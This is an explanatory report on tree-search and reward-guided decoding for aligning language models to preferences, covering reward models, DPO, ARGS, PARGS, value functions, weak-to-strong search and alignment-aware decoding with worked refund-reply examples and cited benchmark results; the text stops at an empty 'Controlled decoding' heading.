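# Tree-search decoding for aligning language models to preferences, and how it is evaluated

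## How language models generate text and how preferences become a reward

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. Decoding turns those probabilities into a response. Tree-search decoding methods generate several continuations of an unfinished response, score them with a signal that reflects human preferences, drop the low-scoring ones and continue from the rest. Researchers study these methods as a way to align a model without retraining it. Aligning here means moving the model's responses towards what people prefer. In this report, "base model" means the model being steered, even if its developers have already trained it to follow instructions, and "guide" means whatever scores the continuations.

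### Next-token probabilities, sampling and temperature

Language models work on tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The vocabulary is fixed and usually holds tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The model computes a raw score for each token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give a toy example in which the prompt is "refund order please" and only four tokens can come next, each standing for an action by a customer-service system. The raw scores are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking for clarification and −1.0 for denying the request. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 64, 20, 14 and 2 percent.

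Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so in this case a little over a third of runs begin with something other than looking up the order. Either way, the decoder appends the chosen token to the text, the model computes new probabilities, and this repeats until the response ends.

A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the sampling is. The decoder divides every raw score by the temperature T before applying softmax. The scores in the toy case then give these probabilities:

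| Next token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate the case | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask for clarification | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

As the temperature T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding, so a method that picks among several samples will have nearly identical candidates to choose from if the temperature is very low. Two other common settings remove unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

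The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the prompt and the tokens before it, so the logarithm of that probability is a sum with one term per token. The number of possible responses grows very fast with length. Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible sequences of 20 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000, so no procedure can inspect them all.

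The most probable response is not necessarily a good one. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of decoding methods, reports that when researchers used exact search to find the most probable output of machine-translation models, it was often an empty string. A search for good responses therefore needs some measure of quality besides the model's probabilities.

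### From pairwise choices to a reward

The usual measure comes from comparisons. Annotators read a prompt and two responses and mark the one they prefer. People find this far easier than giving calibrated scores, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026). A statistical model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, connects the choices to numbers. It posits that each response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that the probability of response A beating response B is the logistic function of their score difference:

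P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

When the scores are equal, A has a 50 percent chance of winning the comparison. A one-point lead raises that chance to 73 percent, and a two-point lead raises it to 88 percent.

A reward model is a network that produces such scores. In the standard construction, as described in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers add a small output layer to a language model that maps the network's internal state at the last token to a single number. They then train the resulting model on the comparisons with the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The loss on a pair is 1.31 if the model scores the chosen response one point below the rejected one, and 0.31 if it scores the chosen response one point above. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats reward-model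 training as logistic regression on reward differences.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so the absolute values have no meaning. Scores of 0 and 1 predict the same choices as scores of 100 and 101. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that two reward functions predict identical preferences whenever they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt alone. So a score of 3 on one prompt and 2 on another does not establish that the first response is better. A steered model's average reward is informative only next to another model's average on the same prompts and under the same reward model. Developers often shift the scores so that their mean is zero, which makes them tidier to use but adds no information. *From Approximation to Emergence* advises judging a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons outside its training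 data, its calibration and what happens when people use it, and not reading the raw score as an absolute utility.

Real preferences may not fit the formula. Pukdee and colleagues prove that training then finds the nearest set of preferences that does fit. How much this loses depends on the data. Suppose annotators prefer response A to B, B to C and C to A, each time by 70 to 30. No three scores can reproduce this cycle. If each pair is compared equally often, the best fit gives all three responses the same score, so it predicts a 50 to 50 split for every pair instead of 70 to 30. Lambert also points out that people's preferences can shift while they label many examples in a row, whereas training treats the labels as independent.

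### Raising the reward while staying near the base model

Given a reward model, the obvious aim would be to find the response with the highest score. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for holding back. The reward model is accurate only on text like the text in its training data, and unrestrained maximisation tends to collapse a model's output onto a few high-scoring answers. The standard objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the base model. Write p₀(y | x) for the base model's probability of response y, and p(y | x) for the probability after steering. The task is to choose p so as to maximise

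average reward under p − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under p of log(p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)). It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. β sets how heavily p is penalized for moving away from p₀.

This problem has an exact solution. Call it q:

q(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

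Here Z(x) is the sum of p₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. To prove that q is optimal, we can rewrite the objective in terms of q as β · log Z(x) − β · KL(p ‖ q). The first term does not depend on p, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when p equals q.

The solution multiplies each response's probability under the base model by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward. As an example with made-up numbers, suppose the refund prompt has three possible complete replies. Reply A apologises and promises nothing, reply B asks for the order number, and reply C finds the order and gives a date for the refund.

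| Reply | Base probability | Reward | Solution at β = 1 | Solution at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: apologises only | 0.60 | 0 | 0.279 | 0.002 |
| B: asks for order number | 0.30 | 1 | 0.379 | 0.052 |
| C: gives a refund date | 0.10 | 2 | 0.343 | 0.946 |

At β = 1 the three products are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, 0.3 × e ≈ 0.815 and 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.739. They sum to 2.154, and dividing each product by that sum gives the fourth column. The average reward rises from 0.5 under the base model to 1.06, at a KL divergence of 0.30. At β = 0.25 the exponents are four times as large, so the average reward rises to 1.94 and the divergence to 2.02, close to the 2.30 from always giving reply C. A very large β leaves the base model as it was, and a β near zero maximises reward alone. Adding five points to every reward would not change the probabilities, because the extra factor appears in every product and in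 the sum, and so cancels.

The table also shows the risk of relying on the reward model. If the reward model has overrated reply C, perhaps because the refund date is made up, about a third of customers receive the bad answer at β = 1, and nearly all do at β = 0.25.

With three replies the sum Z(x) is trivial. With every possible response it is out of reach, and even an estimate is expensive. Rafailov and colleagues found a way round it for training, which they called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Rearranging the solution expresses the reward through the two distributions:

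r(x, y) = β · log(q(y | x) / p₀(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so subtracting one response's score from another's cancels it, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only these differences. DPO can therefore train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It raises the model's probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the model before tuning. The log-ratio of the tuned model's probability to the untuned model's is itself a reward, which is why the paper's subtitle calls a language model "secretly a reward model". In the refund example with β = 1, the log-ratios for replies A, B and C are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23, spaced exactly one point apart like the original rewards. This match holds for the exact solution, which a real network only approximates, so in practice it depends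 on how well the model is trained. The "untuned" model has usually already had some supervised training on example responses.

### Changing the weights or changing the decoding

DPO and the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), both change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In RLHF, the model generates responses, a reward model scores them, and an optimiser makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Both methods produce a new model that can generate text by ordinary sampling, with no extra computation per response. The alternative is to leave the weights unchanged and pursue the same objective during generation.

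This has practical advantages. Fine-tuning a large model is expensive and takes engineering effort, which is the motivation Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) give in *Weak-to-Strong Search*. Often the person who wants different behaviour cannot fine-tune the model at all because they have no access to its weights, and *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) gives this as a main attraction of working at inference time. A guide is also reusable. Zhou and colleagues use one small tuned model and its untuned version, each with 7 billion parameters, to steer several open models of up to 70 billion parameters as well as GPT-3.5, a closed model from OpenAI. Developers would have to fine-tune each of these models separately.

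Preferences also differ between people and change over time. Zhou and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to train a new large model from scratch for each individual, whereas swapping the guide takes comparatively little computation. The same user may also want different qualities at different times. *PITA* (2025), which describes a method for steering a frozen model with a small guidance model, lists helpfulness, correctness and sentiment among the possible criteria. However, steering requires extra computation for every response, while training is done once. For a model that answers millions of similar requests under one stable set of preferences, retraining may well take less computation overall.

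*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) divides decoding methods into those that select among complete responses and those that alter the probabilities of individual tokens. Best-of-N sampling, the simplest method, selects among complete responses. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) describe it as an algorithm that draws N responses independently from the base model, scores each with the reward model, and returns the one with the highest score. They count it among the most widely used methods of its kind, and Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques, spending extra computation on a single query.

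In the refund example, best-of-4 returns reply C whenever at least one of the four draws is C, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 percent. It returns B 53 percent of the time and A 13 percent. With 16 draws, the share of C rises to 81 percent. Raising N therefore works somewhat like lowering β, but the resulting distributions differ. At β = 1, C also has a 34 percent share, but A has 28 percent, compared with 13 percent under best-of-4.

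Best-of-N needs only finished text from the base model, not token probabilities, which commercial interfaces increasingly withhold, according to Welleck and colleagues. Its weakness is that the reward model scores a response only once it is complete. A candidate that goes wrong in its first sentence therefore takes as much computation to generate as a good one, and a promising opening gets only one continuation. Zhou and colleagues treat best-of-N as the limiting case of their own search, with a single pruning step at the end. Pruning earlier requires scoring unfinished responses.

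## Scoring a response before it is finished

Because people compare complete responses, their choices give no direct score for an unfinished response, or prefix. A search has to estimate the prefix's value, which is the reward it will lead to. Researchers have three main ways to estimate it: apply an ordinary reward model to the prefix as if it were finished, train a separate network to predict the final reward, or compare the probabilities that two small language models give the prefix.

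### What a prefix is worth

The value of a prefix depends on which model writes the rest. In the refund example, suppose replies B and C both begin with "I can help with that", while reply A is entirely an apology. The base model picks the helpful opening 40 percent of the time. After that opening, it asks for the order number (reward 1) 75 percent of the time and gives a refund date (reward 2) 25 percent of the time. If the base model finishes the reply, the helpful opening is worth 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.25 on average, and the apology is worth 0.

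A steered model would give the refund date more often, so under steering the opening is worth more than 1.25. The objective from the previous section, reward minus β times the KL divergence, leads to this definition:

V(x, y′) = β · log E[exp(r(x, y)/β)]

Here y′ is the prefix and E is the average over the base model's completions y of that prefix. *PITA* gives the formula in this form. For a finished response, V is the reward. For an empty response, V is β · log Z(x), with the same Z(x) as before. For the helpful opening at β = 1, V is log(0.75e + 0.25e²), or about 1.36.

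There is another way to arrive at 1.36. If the optimally steered model writes the rest, it earns an average reward of 1.48 and pays a KL penalty of 0.12 for departing from the base model. Papers differ over which of these quantities they call the value, and the gaps widen as β falls:

| Worth of the helpful opening | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model writes the rest: average reward | 1.25 | 1.25 |
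| Steered model writes the rest: reward minus penalty (V) | 1.36 | 1.67 |
| Steered model writes the rest: reward alone | 1.48 | 1.95 |

With exact values, a decoder would not need to search. It could multiply each continuation's base probability by exp(V/β), rescale, and sample. For the two openings at β = 1, the products are 0.4 × e^1.36 ≈ 1.55 and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the helpful opening gets 72 percent, which is the combined share of replies B and C in the optimal solution. But an exact V, like Z(x), is infeasible to compute for real text, and all the methods below estimate it.

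### Applying an ordinary reward model to a prefix

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024) use the simplest approach in *ARGS*. At each step, their decoder takes the base model's k most likely next tokens and appends each in turn to the text so far. The reward model scores each of these prefixes as though it were a complete response. The decoder multiplies that score by a weight w, adds it to the token's raw score from the base model, and in the greedy version picks the token with the highest total. Only the reward model needs training. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) still uses the method as a baseline, with k = 25 and w at 0.5 or 1.

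Khanov and colleagues report that the average reward was 19.56 percent higher than with greedy decoding, and that GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the steered response or called a tie in 64.33 percent of comparisons. The percentage increase is hard to interpret because rewards have no natural zero.

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that training does not determine a reward model's scores for unfinished responses, because the training loss includes only the scores of complete ones. They prove that two reward models can agree on every complete response and differ by any amount on unfinished ones. In the extreme case, a reward model gives zero to every unfinished response and the correct reward to every complete one. This model fits the training comparisons perfectly, but a decoder using it would choose every token except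 the last just as the base model does.

The theorem shows what training allows, but a real network may well behave better, because half a summary looks much like a short summary. In the same paper's tests, ARGS clearly beats ordinary sampling on summaries. The objection is better read as a warning that the signal is accidental.

To address this, Rashid and colleagues propose training the reward model on prefixes too. They cut the preferred and rejected responses to the same length, give each prefix the label of its full response, and apply the usual Bradley–Terry loss, repeating this for a random sample of lengths. A single label may be wrong, since a rejected response can have the better first sentence, but these errors average out. They prove that with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the difference between two prefix scores becomes the log-odds that a completion of the first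 beats a completion of the second. However, this result applies to completions as they occur in the preference data, and the base model may continue the prefixes quite differently.

Rashid and colleagues also prove that their decoder does not match the solution of any single reward problem. It draws each token with a probability proportional to the base model's probability times the exponential of the weighted prefix score. They show that this equals the ratio of two optimal distributions, one for prefixes that end at the current token and one for prefixes a token shorter. These distributions solve different problems because each prefix length has its own reward. Matching the optimum for complete responses would require summing over a number of continuations that grows exponentially with length. Rashid and colleagues accept the mismatch so that the decoder's running time grows only linearly.

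They call the method PARGS and compare it with others on Reddit posts to be summarised, with GPT2-large as the base model, and on the general instructions of the UltraFeedback dataset, with Zephyr-7B. A reward model other than the retrained one scored 100 responses per method:

| Method | What the guide scores | Summaries | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary top-k sampling | no guide | −0.11 | −0.18 |
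| Controlled decoding | prefixes, with a trained value function | 0.32 | −0.04 |
| ARGS | prefixes, with an ordinary reward model | 1.57 | 0.01 |
| PARGS | prefixes, with the retrained reward model | 2.36 | 0.21 |
| Best-of-10 | complete responses | 2.20 | 1.15 |
| DPO | no guide, retrained language model | 0.81 | −0.57 |

PARGS samples tokens whereas ARGS picks them greedily, so sampling may explain part of the gap. With greedy decoding, PARGS scores 2.06 on summaries against 1.57 for ARGS, each with a standard error of about 0.2. GPT-4 rated the PARGS summary better than the ARGS summary in 73 percent of pairs. On English-to-German translation, ARGS lowered the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, from 31.7 to 29.4, and greedy PARGS raised it to 33.2. The margins of error for translation are around ±3.5 points, too wide for a firm conclusion.

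Best-of-10 never scores a prefix, yet it comes out far ahead on UltraFeedback. It also did better on a dialogue task with Llama-2-7b, scoring 0.17 against −0.88 for PARGS. In GPT-4's evaluations, PARGS beat best-of-10 in only 36 percent of dialogue pairs and 29 percent of UltraFeedback pairs, with ties in another 11 and 19 percent. The advantage of PARGS is that it needs less computation. Best-of-10 adds nine times the base model's computation, while PARGS adds 4.3 times with GPT2-large and only about 0.5 times with Llama-2-7b, because there the reward model is about twenty times smaller than the base model.

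### Training a network to predict the final reward

The alternative is to train a value function directly. *Iterative Value Function Optimization for Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025; later retitled *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*) does this with Monte Carlo estimates, which are averages over random samples. The base model generates four responses to each training prompt, and a reward model scores them. Every prefix of a response gets that response's final score as its target. A small language model with a single numerical output learns to predict these targets by minimising the squared error.

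The same opening leads to a score of 1 in some samples and 2 in others. Squared error is smallest at the mean, so the network learns the average reward under whichever model wrote the samples. For the helpful opening, that average is 1.25. Liu and colleagues define their target as the reward under the optimally steered model without the penalty, which is 1.48 in the example, so the first round of training fits the network to the wrong value.

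To address this, they repeat the process on-policy, using text from the current steered model. The value function from the first round steers the base model, the steered model generates new responses, and the value function is trained again on those. Because the steered model's responses are better than the base model's, the averages move up towards the intended target.

For summaries, Liu and colleagues used a fine-tuned Llama base model with 3 billion parameters and 300 test posts, keeping the search procedure fixed and changing only the guide. The average reward was 3.2 without steering, 3.55 with ARGS, 4.05 with FUDGE and 4.15 with VAS. FUDGE and VAS are earlier methods that train a value function on the base model's samples. Liu and colleagues' method reached 4.25 after one round and 4.3 after two. In multi-turn dialogue with an 8-billion-parameter base model, ARGS scored 2.1, FUDGE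 and VAS around 2.7, and the new method 2.8 after one round and 3.1 after two. The second round therefore made a visible difference in dialogue but almost none for summaries, and a third raised the dialogue score only to 3.15.

The reward model that produced these scores also supplied the training targets, so high scores partly reflect how well the network learned that model's preferences. Two tests used an outside judge. GPT-4 preferred the steered dialogue responses to the base model's in 77.5 percent of comparisons, compared with 72.5 percent for DPO, 68.5 percent for VAS and 64.9 percent for FUDGE. On AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following benchmark where a judge model compares responses with those of a GPT-4 model, the method reached a length-adjusted win rate of 26.0 percent and beat both FUDGE and VAS.

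These results conflict with those of Rashid and colleagues. In their tests the trained value function, a FUDGE-style version of controlled decoding, did much worse than ARGS on summaries, whereas here FUDGE does much better than ARGS. The two papers used different base models and decoders. Rashid and colleagues guided individual tokens, while Liu and colleagues compared whole blocks of text. Both groups also had to set up the competing methods themselves. I would conclude only that a score and the procedure that uses it have to be tested together, and would not draw a general ranking of reward models and value functions from either paper.

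*PITA* does not use a reward model. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a response's reward equals the reward of a reference response plus the log-odds of beating it. *PITA* uses the base model's greedy completion of the current prefix as the reference, so V becomes the reference's reward plus a soft average of log-odds. The training data are win-or-lose judgements between two completions. The current steered model generates a prefix, the base model completes it once by random sampling and once greedily, and a small network learns to predict how often the random completion wins. In the paper's tests on mathematical reasoning and sentiment, this did about as well as a method given the true reward and better than one that first fits a reward model to preferences.

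Two details limit how far this carries over to tree search. First, the exact formula averages the exponentials of the log-odds, whereas the decoder uses the network's estimate of the average chance of winning. Suppose β = 1 and a prefix's completions win 90 percent of the time in half the cases and 10 percent in the other half. The average odds are (9 + 0.11)/2 ≈ 4.6, but the average chance of winning is 50 percent, which gives odds of 1. The decoder therefore treats this prefix like one whose completions all win half the time, although a steered model could do much better with the first prefix. Second, the reward of the greedy completion is unknown. It cancels when the decoder compares next tokens after one prefix, but not when it compares prefixes on different branches, because each has its own greedy completion.

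### Scoring with a tuned and an untuned model

The third source of scores is a guide pair, which consists of a small language model tuned on preferences and the same model before that tuning. A prefix's score is its log-probability under the tuned model minus its log-probability under the untuned one. Zhou and colleagues build their search on this score because such pairs are freely available and need no further training.

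Write t for the tuned model and u for the untuned one, and assume that t is the exact solution from the previous section, with u as its starting point:

t(y | x) = u(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The probability that a language model begins its response with the prefix y′ is the sum of the probabilities of all responses that begin that way. Summing both sides over these responses, and taking the common factor u(y′ | x) out of the right-hand side, gives:

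t(y′ | x) = u(y′ | x) · E[exp(r(x, y)/β)] / Z(x)

The average is over the untuned model's completions of y′. By the definition of value it equals exp(V(x, y′)/β), and Z(x) equals exp(V(x)/β), where V(x) is the value of the empty response. Dividing by u(y′ | x), taking logarithms and multiplying by β leaves:

β · log(t(y′ | x) / u(y′ | x)) = V(x, y′) − V(x)

V(x) is the same for every candidate response to a prompt, and the factor β does not affect the ranking, so ranking prefixes by log-ratio ranks them by value.

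The original papers derive this result token by token. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, a sequel to the DPO paper, treat text generation as a series of decisions in which each token is an action. They show that a token's log-ratio, times β, equals any reward received at that point plus the change in value. When these terms are summed over the tokens, the intermediate values cancel and only the first and last values remain. Zhou and colleagues repeat the argument in an appendix, as do Ding, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *W2S-AlignTree*, which uses the same score in a Monte Carlo tree search.

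A chunk is a run of tokens that the search scores together. The refund example shows the cancellation with two chunks. Suppose the untuned small model has the probabilities used so far and the tuned one is the exact solution at β = 1. Then V(x) = log 2.154 ≈ 0.77.

| Chunk | Untuned | Tuned | Log-ratio of chunk | Running total | Value minus 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology (complete) | 0.60 | 0.279 | −0.77 | −0.77 | 0 − 0.77 |
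| Helpful opening | 0.40 | 0.722 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 1.36 − 0.77 |
| … then asks for order number | 0.75 | 0.525 | −0.36 | 0.23 | 1 − 0.77 |
| … then gives refund date | 0.25 | 0.475 | 0.64 | 1.23 | 2 − 0.77 |

After one chunk, the search can already rank the helpful opening above the apology without a reward model or a finished reply. Asking for the order number is a decent answer, but it gets a negative score because the opening had a value of 1.36 and the reply with this ending has a value of only 1. A chunk's log-ratio measures how much that chunk changes the value, so the search should compare candidates by the running total of their log-ratios.

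Ding and colleagues' formula for the final score mistakenly divides one log-probability by the other. Their algorithm subtracts instead, as the derivation requires. Dividing would rank the apology first, with a score of 2.50 against 0.81 and 0.46 for the other two replies.

The pair also avoids the objection to ARGS. A reward model can give a prefix any score, but a language model's probability for a prefix is the sum of its probabilities for the complete responses that begin with it. Training that fixes the probabilities of all complete responses therefore fixes those of the prefixes too. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with a summarisation model trained with DPO using only labels for whole summaries. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. The per-token log-ratios changed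 at the wrong words and barely changed elsewhere. The researchers acknowledge that they have only a few hand-picked examples and call for larger studies.

### Is the tuned model optimal for the right reward?

The derivation assumed that the tuned model is the exact optimum for the reward people care about. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every language model is optimal for some reward. For any two models t and u, if we define the reward of a complete response as β · log(t/u), the identity holds with V(x) = 0. A badly tuned pair therefore still gives consistent values, but for the wrong reward, and we can't detect the error from the scores alone.

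Rafailov and colleagues observe that when DPO follows supervised fine-tuning, as it usually does, it lowers the probability of both the chosen and rejected responses while widening the gap between them. The lost probability shifts to responses outside the training data, which no annotator has judged. A search for high log-ratios may well lead to these responses.

Experiments on a related score support the same conclusion. By the same algebra, searching for the text with the highest probability under the tuned model is equivalent to maximising reward plus a bonus for text that is likely under the untuned model. Rafailov and colleagues tried this with a DPO-trained summariser of 2.8 billion parameters. Keeping five candidates instead of one raised its win rate against the preferred human-labelled summaries by 10 to 15 percent, with GPT-4 as judge. With more candidates, the summaries became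 extremely long and the win rate fell, a case of over-optimisation. Zhou and colleagues ran the same kind of search on general instruction-tuned models and found no consistent gain. With 16 candidates, the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 22.9 to 21.9 percent. They attribute this to a mismatch between the reward implicit in these models and the judge's preferences. If so, tuning that makes a model generally useful does not necessarily make it a good guide for search.

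### Does it matter that another model writes the rest?

In the derivation, V is an average over completions by the small untuned model. Equivalently, it is the value of having the small tuned model write the rest, minus the penalty for doing so. But in weak-to-strong search, a large base model writes the rest. This difference doesn't affect finished responses, because there is nothing left to write and the score is the reward minus a constant. It matters only for prefixes, which the score is meant to evaluate.

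Suppose the large model follows the helpful opening with an invented refund date 60 percent of the time, earning a reward of −3, and otherwise asks for the order number, earning 1. When the large model continues the opening, it is then worth 0.6 × (−3) + 0.4 × 1 = −1.4, less than the apology. If the small models hardly ever invent dates, their scores stay at about 0.59 for the opening and −0.77 for the apology, so the search keeps the opening. The search may still recover if it samples four continuations, because the chance that all four contain an invented date is 0.6⁴, or 13 percent, and the small models can reject the bad ones. But this relies on the small models correctly scoring a kind of reply they would rarely produce.

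Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the value is "not necessarily achievable by the searched policy" and treat it as an approximation. Their results suggest that its quality depends on the task. If prefix scores were exact, using shorter chunks to score more often should never hurt. Short chunks worked best for steering film reviews towards positive sentiment, but an intermediate length worked best for summaries. They attribute the difference to the running score being a better guide to the final reward in the simpler sentiment task.

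Liu and colleagues provide indirect evidence that a guide can still work when the text it scores comes from a different model than its training text. They trained a value function on responses from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and used it to steer models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The average reward rose by 11.5, 11.8 and 12.8 points respectively, so the model that had supplied the training text had no advantage. They also steered a safety-trained model on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. With a value function trained on an uncensored model's responses, 97.5 percent of its answers were safe, compared with 96.1 percent when the value function was trained on the safety-trained model's own responses. Liu and colleagues suspect that the uncensored model's more varied answers were better training data. However, all these models belong to the Llama 3 family, whereas Zhou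 and colleagues steer Llama models with a pair of 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models, which differ much more from the models they guide.

### The power-law assumption

Ding and colleagues try to close this gap with a proof that the weak pair ranks responses as the strong model's own ideal reward would. Call the strong untuned model u_s, and call its optimally tuned version t_s. The proof assumes that the weak tuned model's probabilities are proportional to t_s raised to a power α, and the weak untuned model's to u_s raised to the same α. Taking logarithms and subtracting then gives:

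weak score = α · (strong reward) + constant

Since α is positive, both scores rank all complete responses in the same order. The algebra is correct, but the result depends on the assumption. Raising probabilities to a positive power never changes which of two responses is more likely, so GPT-2 would have to rank every possible summary of a post exactly as an 8-billion-parameter Llama model does, both before and after tuning. That seems unlikely, since GPT-2 is the weaker model.

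The two powers also have to be equal. If the tuned model has power a and the untuned one power b, the same subtraction gives:

weak score = a · (strong reward) + β · (a − b) · log u_s(y | x) + constant

The additional term raises or lowers a response's score according to how likely the response is under the strong untuned model, whatever its quality. Log-probabilities of long texts are large in magnitude, so even a slight mismatch between a and b can change the score substantially. With β = 1, a = 1 and b = 0.95, a response with a log-probability of −80 gains 0.05 × 40 = 2 points over one with a log-probability of −120, which equals the gap between the best and worst refund replies. Longer responses usually have lower log-probabilities, so the error would favour short responses here and long ones if b were larger than a.

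Ding and colleagues allow for imperfect models by adding an error term, and argue that candidates keep their order if the error is small or similar across them. Two responses keep their order as long as their errors differ by less than α times the gap in their rewards. The proof does not bound the error, so whether this condition holds for a particular pair of models has to be tested experimentally.

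Even a perfect power law would not be enough to justify pruning, because the proof covers only complete responses. Suppose one opening always leads to a reward of 1. Another leads to a reward of 2 with probability 0.4, and otherwise to one of four replies with reward 0, each with probability 0.15. For the strong model at β = 1, the openings have values of 1 and 1.27, so the second is better. A weak model with α = 0.5 spreads its probability more evenly across the replies, which lowers the probability of the good one from 40 to 29 percent. Apart from a shared constant, the weak pair scores the openings at 0.50 and 0.40. A search that keeps only one opening therefore discards the better one, and rescoring the finished responses cannot recover it.

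## Reweighting tokens and pruning partial responses

A decoder can use a prefix score in two ways. It can multiply the score into the base model's next-token probabilities and choose each token from the altered distribution, or it can sample several continuations from the unaltered model and keep the ones with the highest scores. Reweighting can promote a token that the base model would rarely choose, but it requires the model's probabilities. Selection needs only the generated text, so it suits closed models, but it cannot return anything better than the best continuation the base model produces.

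### Copying the effect of tuning, token by token

ARGS is a reweighting method, since it adds a reward model's score to each token's raw score. A guide pair can supply the addition instead. Write p₀ for the base model, t for the small tuned model and u for its untuned version. The rule, as Zhou and colleagues give it, is:

log p(token) = log p₀(token) + w · [log t(token) − log u(token)] + constant

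Every probability depends on the prompt and the text so far, and the constant makes the new probabilities add up to one. The weight w, which Zhou and colleagues write as 1/β, sets how strong the steering is. Tuning multiplied the small model's probability for each token by some factor, and the rule relies on the assumption that tuning the large model would have multiplied its probabilities by similar factors. This is why the method is called emulated fine-tuning or proxy tuning.

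In the refund example, tuning raised the small model's probability of the helpful opening from 40 to 72 percent, a factor of 1.80, and lowered that of the apology from 60 to 28 percent, a factor of about 0.47. Suppose a large model opens with the apology 70 percent of the time and with the helpful opening 30 percent of the time, and treat each opening as a single token. With w = 1, multiplying the large model's probabilities by these factors gives 0.3 × 1.80 = 0.54 for the helpful opening and 0.7 × 0.47 ≈ 0.33 for the apology. After normalization, the helpful opening has a probability of 62 percent. With w = 4, which raises each factor to the fourth power, it has a probability of 99 percent.

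The rule combines probabilities token by token, so all three models must share a vocabulary. Zhou and colleagues could use their GPT-2 pair to steer larger GPT-2 models, but not Llama models, which split text differently. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this requirement by converting each model's predictions into probabilities for the next byte of text. This allowed a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 models to steer Llama-3.1-8B, and the steered model consistently outperformed both the unsteered Llama model and the small tuned one. The decoder still needs the base model's probabilities, so it cannot be used with closed models.

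*Alignment-Aware Decoding* uses the log-ratio more aggressively, because even an optimally tuned model keeps some of the untuned model's biases. In the refund example at β = 1, the optimally tuned model asks for the order number 38 percent of the time and gives a refund date 34 percent of the time, although the refund date has the higher reward. The untuned model was three times as likely to ask for the order number as to give a refund date, and tuning only partly offset that. Ranking by log-ratio removes the untuned model's influence and puts the refund date first.

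The decoder therefore runs a DPO-tuned model alongside its untuned version. At each step it finds the tuned model's most probable token, discards every token with less than a tenth of that probability, and picks the remaining token with the highest log-ratio of tuned to untuned probability. Without the cut-off, it would pick rare tokens. A token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001 with tuning has a ratio of ten, whereas a comma with a probability of 90 percent in both models has a ratio of one.

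The paper's experiments compare alignment-aware decoding with other ways of using the same two models. The researchers tuned on a tenth of the preference data and, for most datasets, scored the results with a reward model trained on all of it. On UltraFeedback prompts with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average reward was 0.98 for greedy decoding from the tuned model, 1.06 for best-of-2, 1.27 for a form of emulated fine-tuning and 2.22 for alignment-aware decoding. Best-of-2 is a weak baseline, but it uses about as much computation as alignment-aware decoding, which runs two models for every token. On the Skywork dataset, best-of-N matched alignment-aware decoding at N = 4, with about twice the computation, but on two other datasets it still scored lower at N = 50.

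Forty people also made 502 pairwise judgements of responses from a 3-billion-parameter model. They preferred alignment-aware decoding to best-of-2 in 73.5 percent of pairs and to emulated fine-tuning in 70.8 percent, but to greedy decoding from the tuned model in only 58.7 percent. If the judgements were spread evenly over the four baselines, the standard error on that last figure is about 4 points, so the advantage is modest and not very certain. Greedy decoding had scored below both best-of-2 and emulated fine-tuning on the reward model, so the reward scores and the human judgements ranked the baselines differently. The method also needs the checkpoint from before DPO, which developers do not always release, and it gave mixed results on models tuned with reinforcement learning.

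### Controlled decoding

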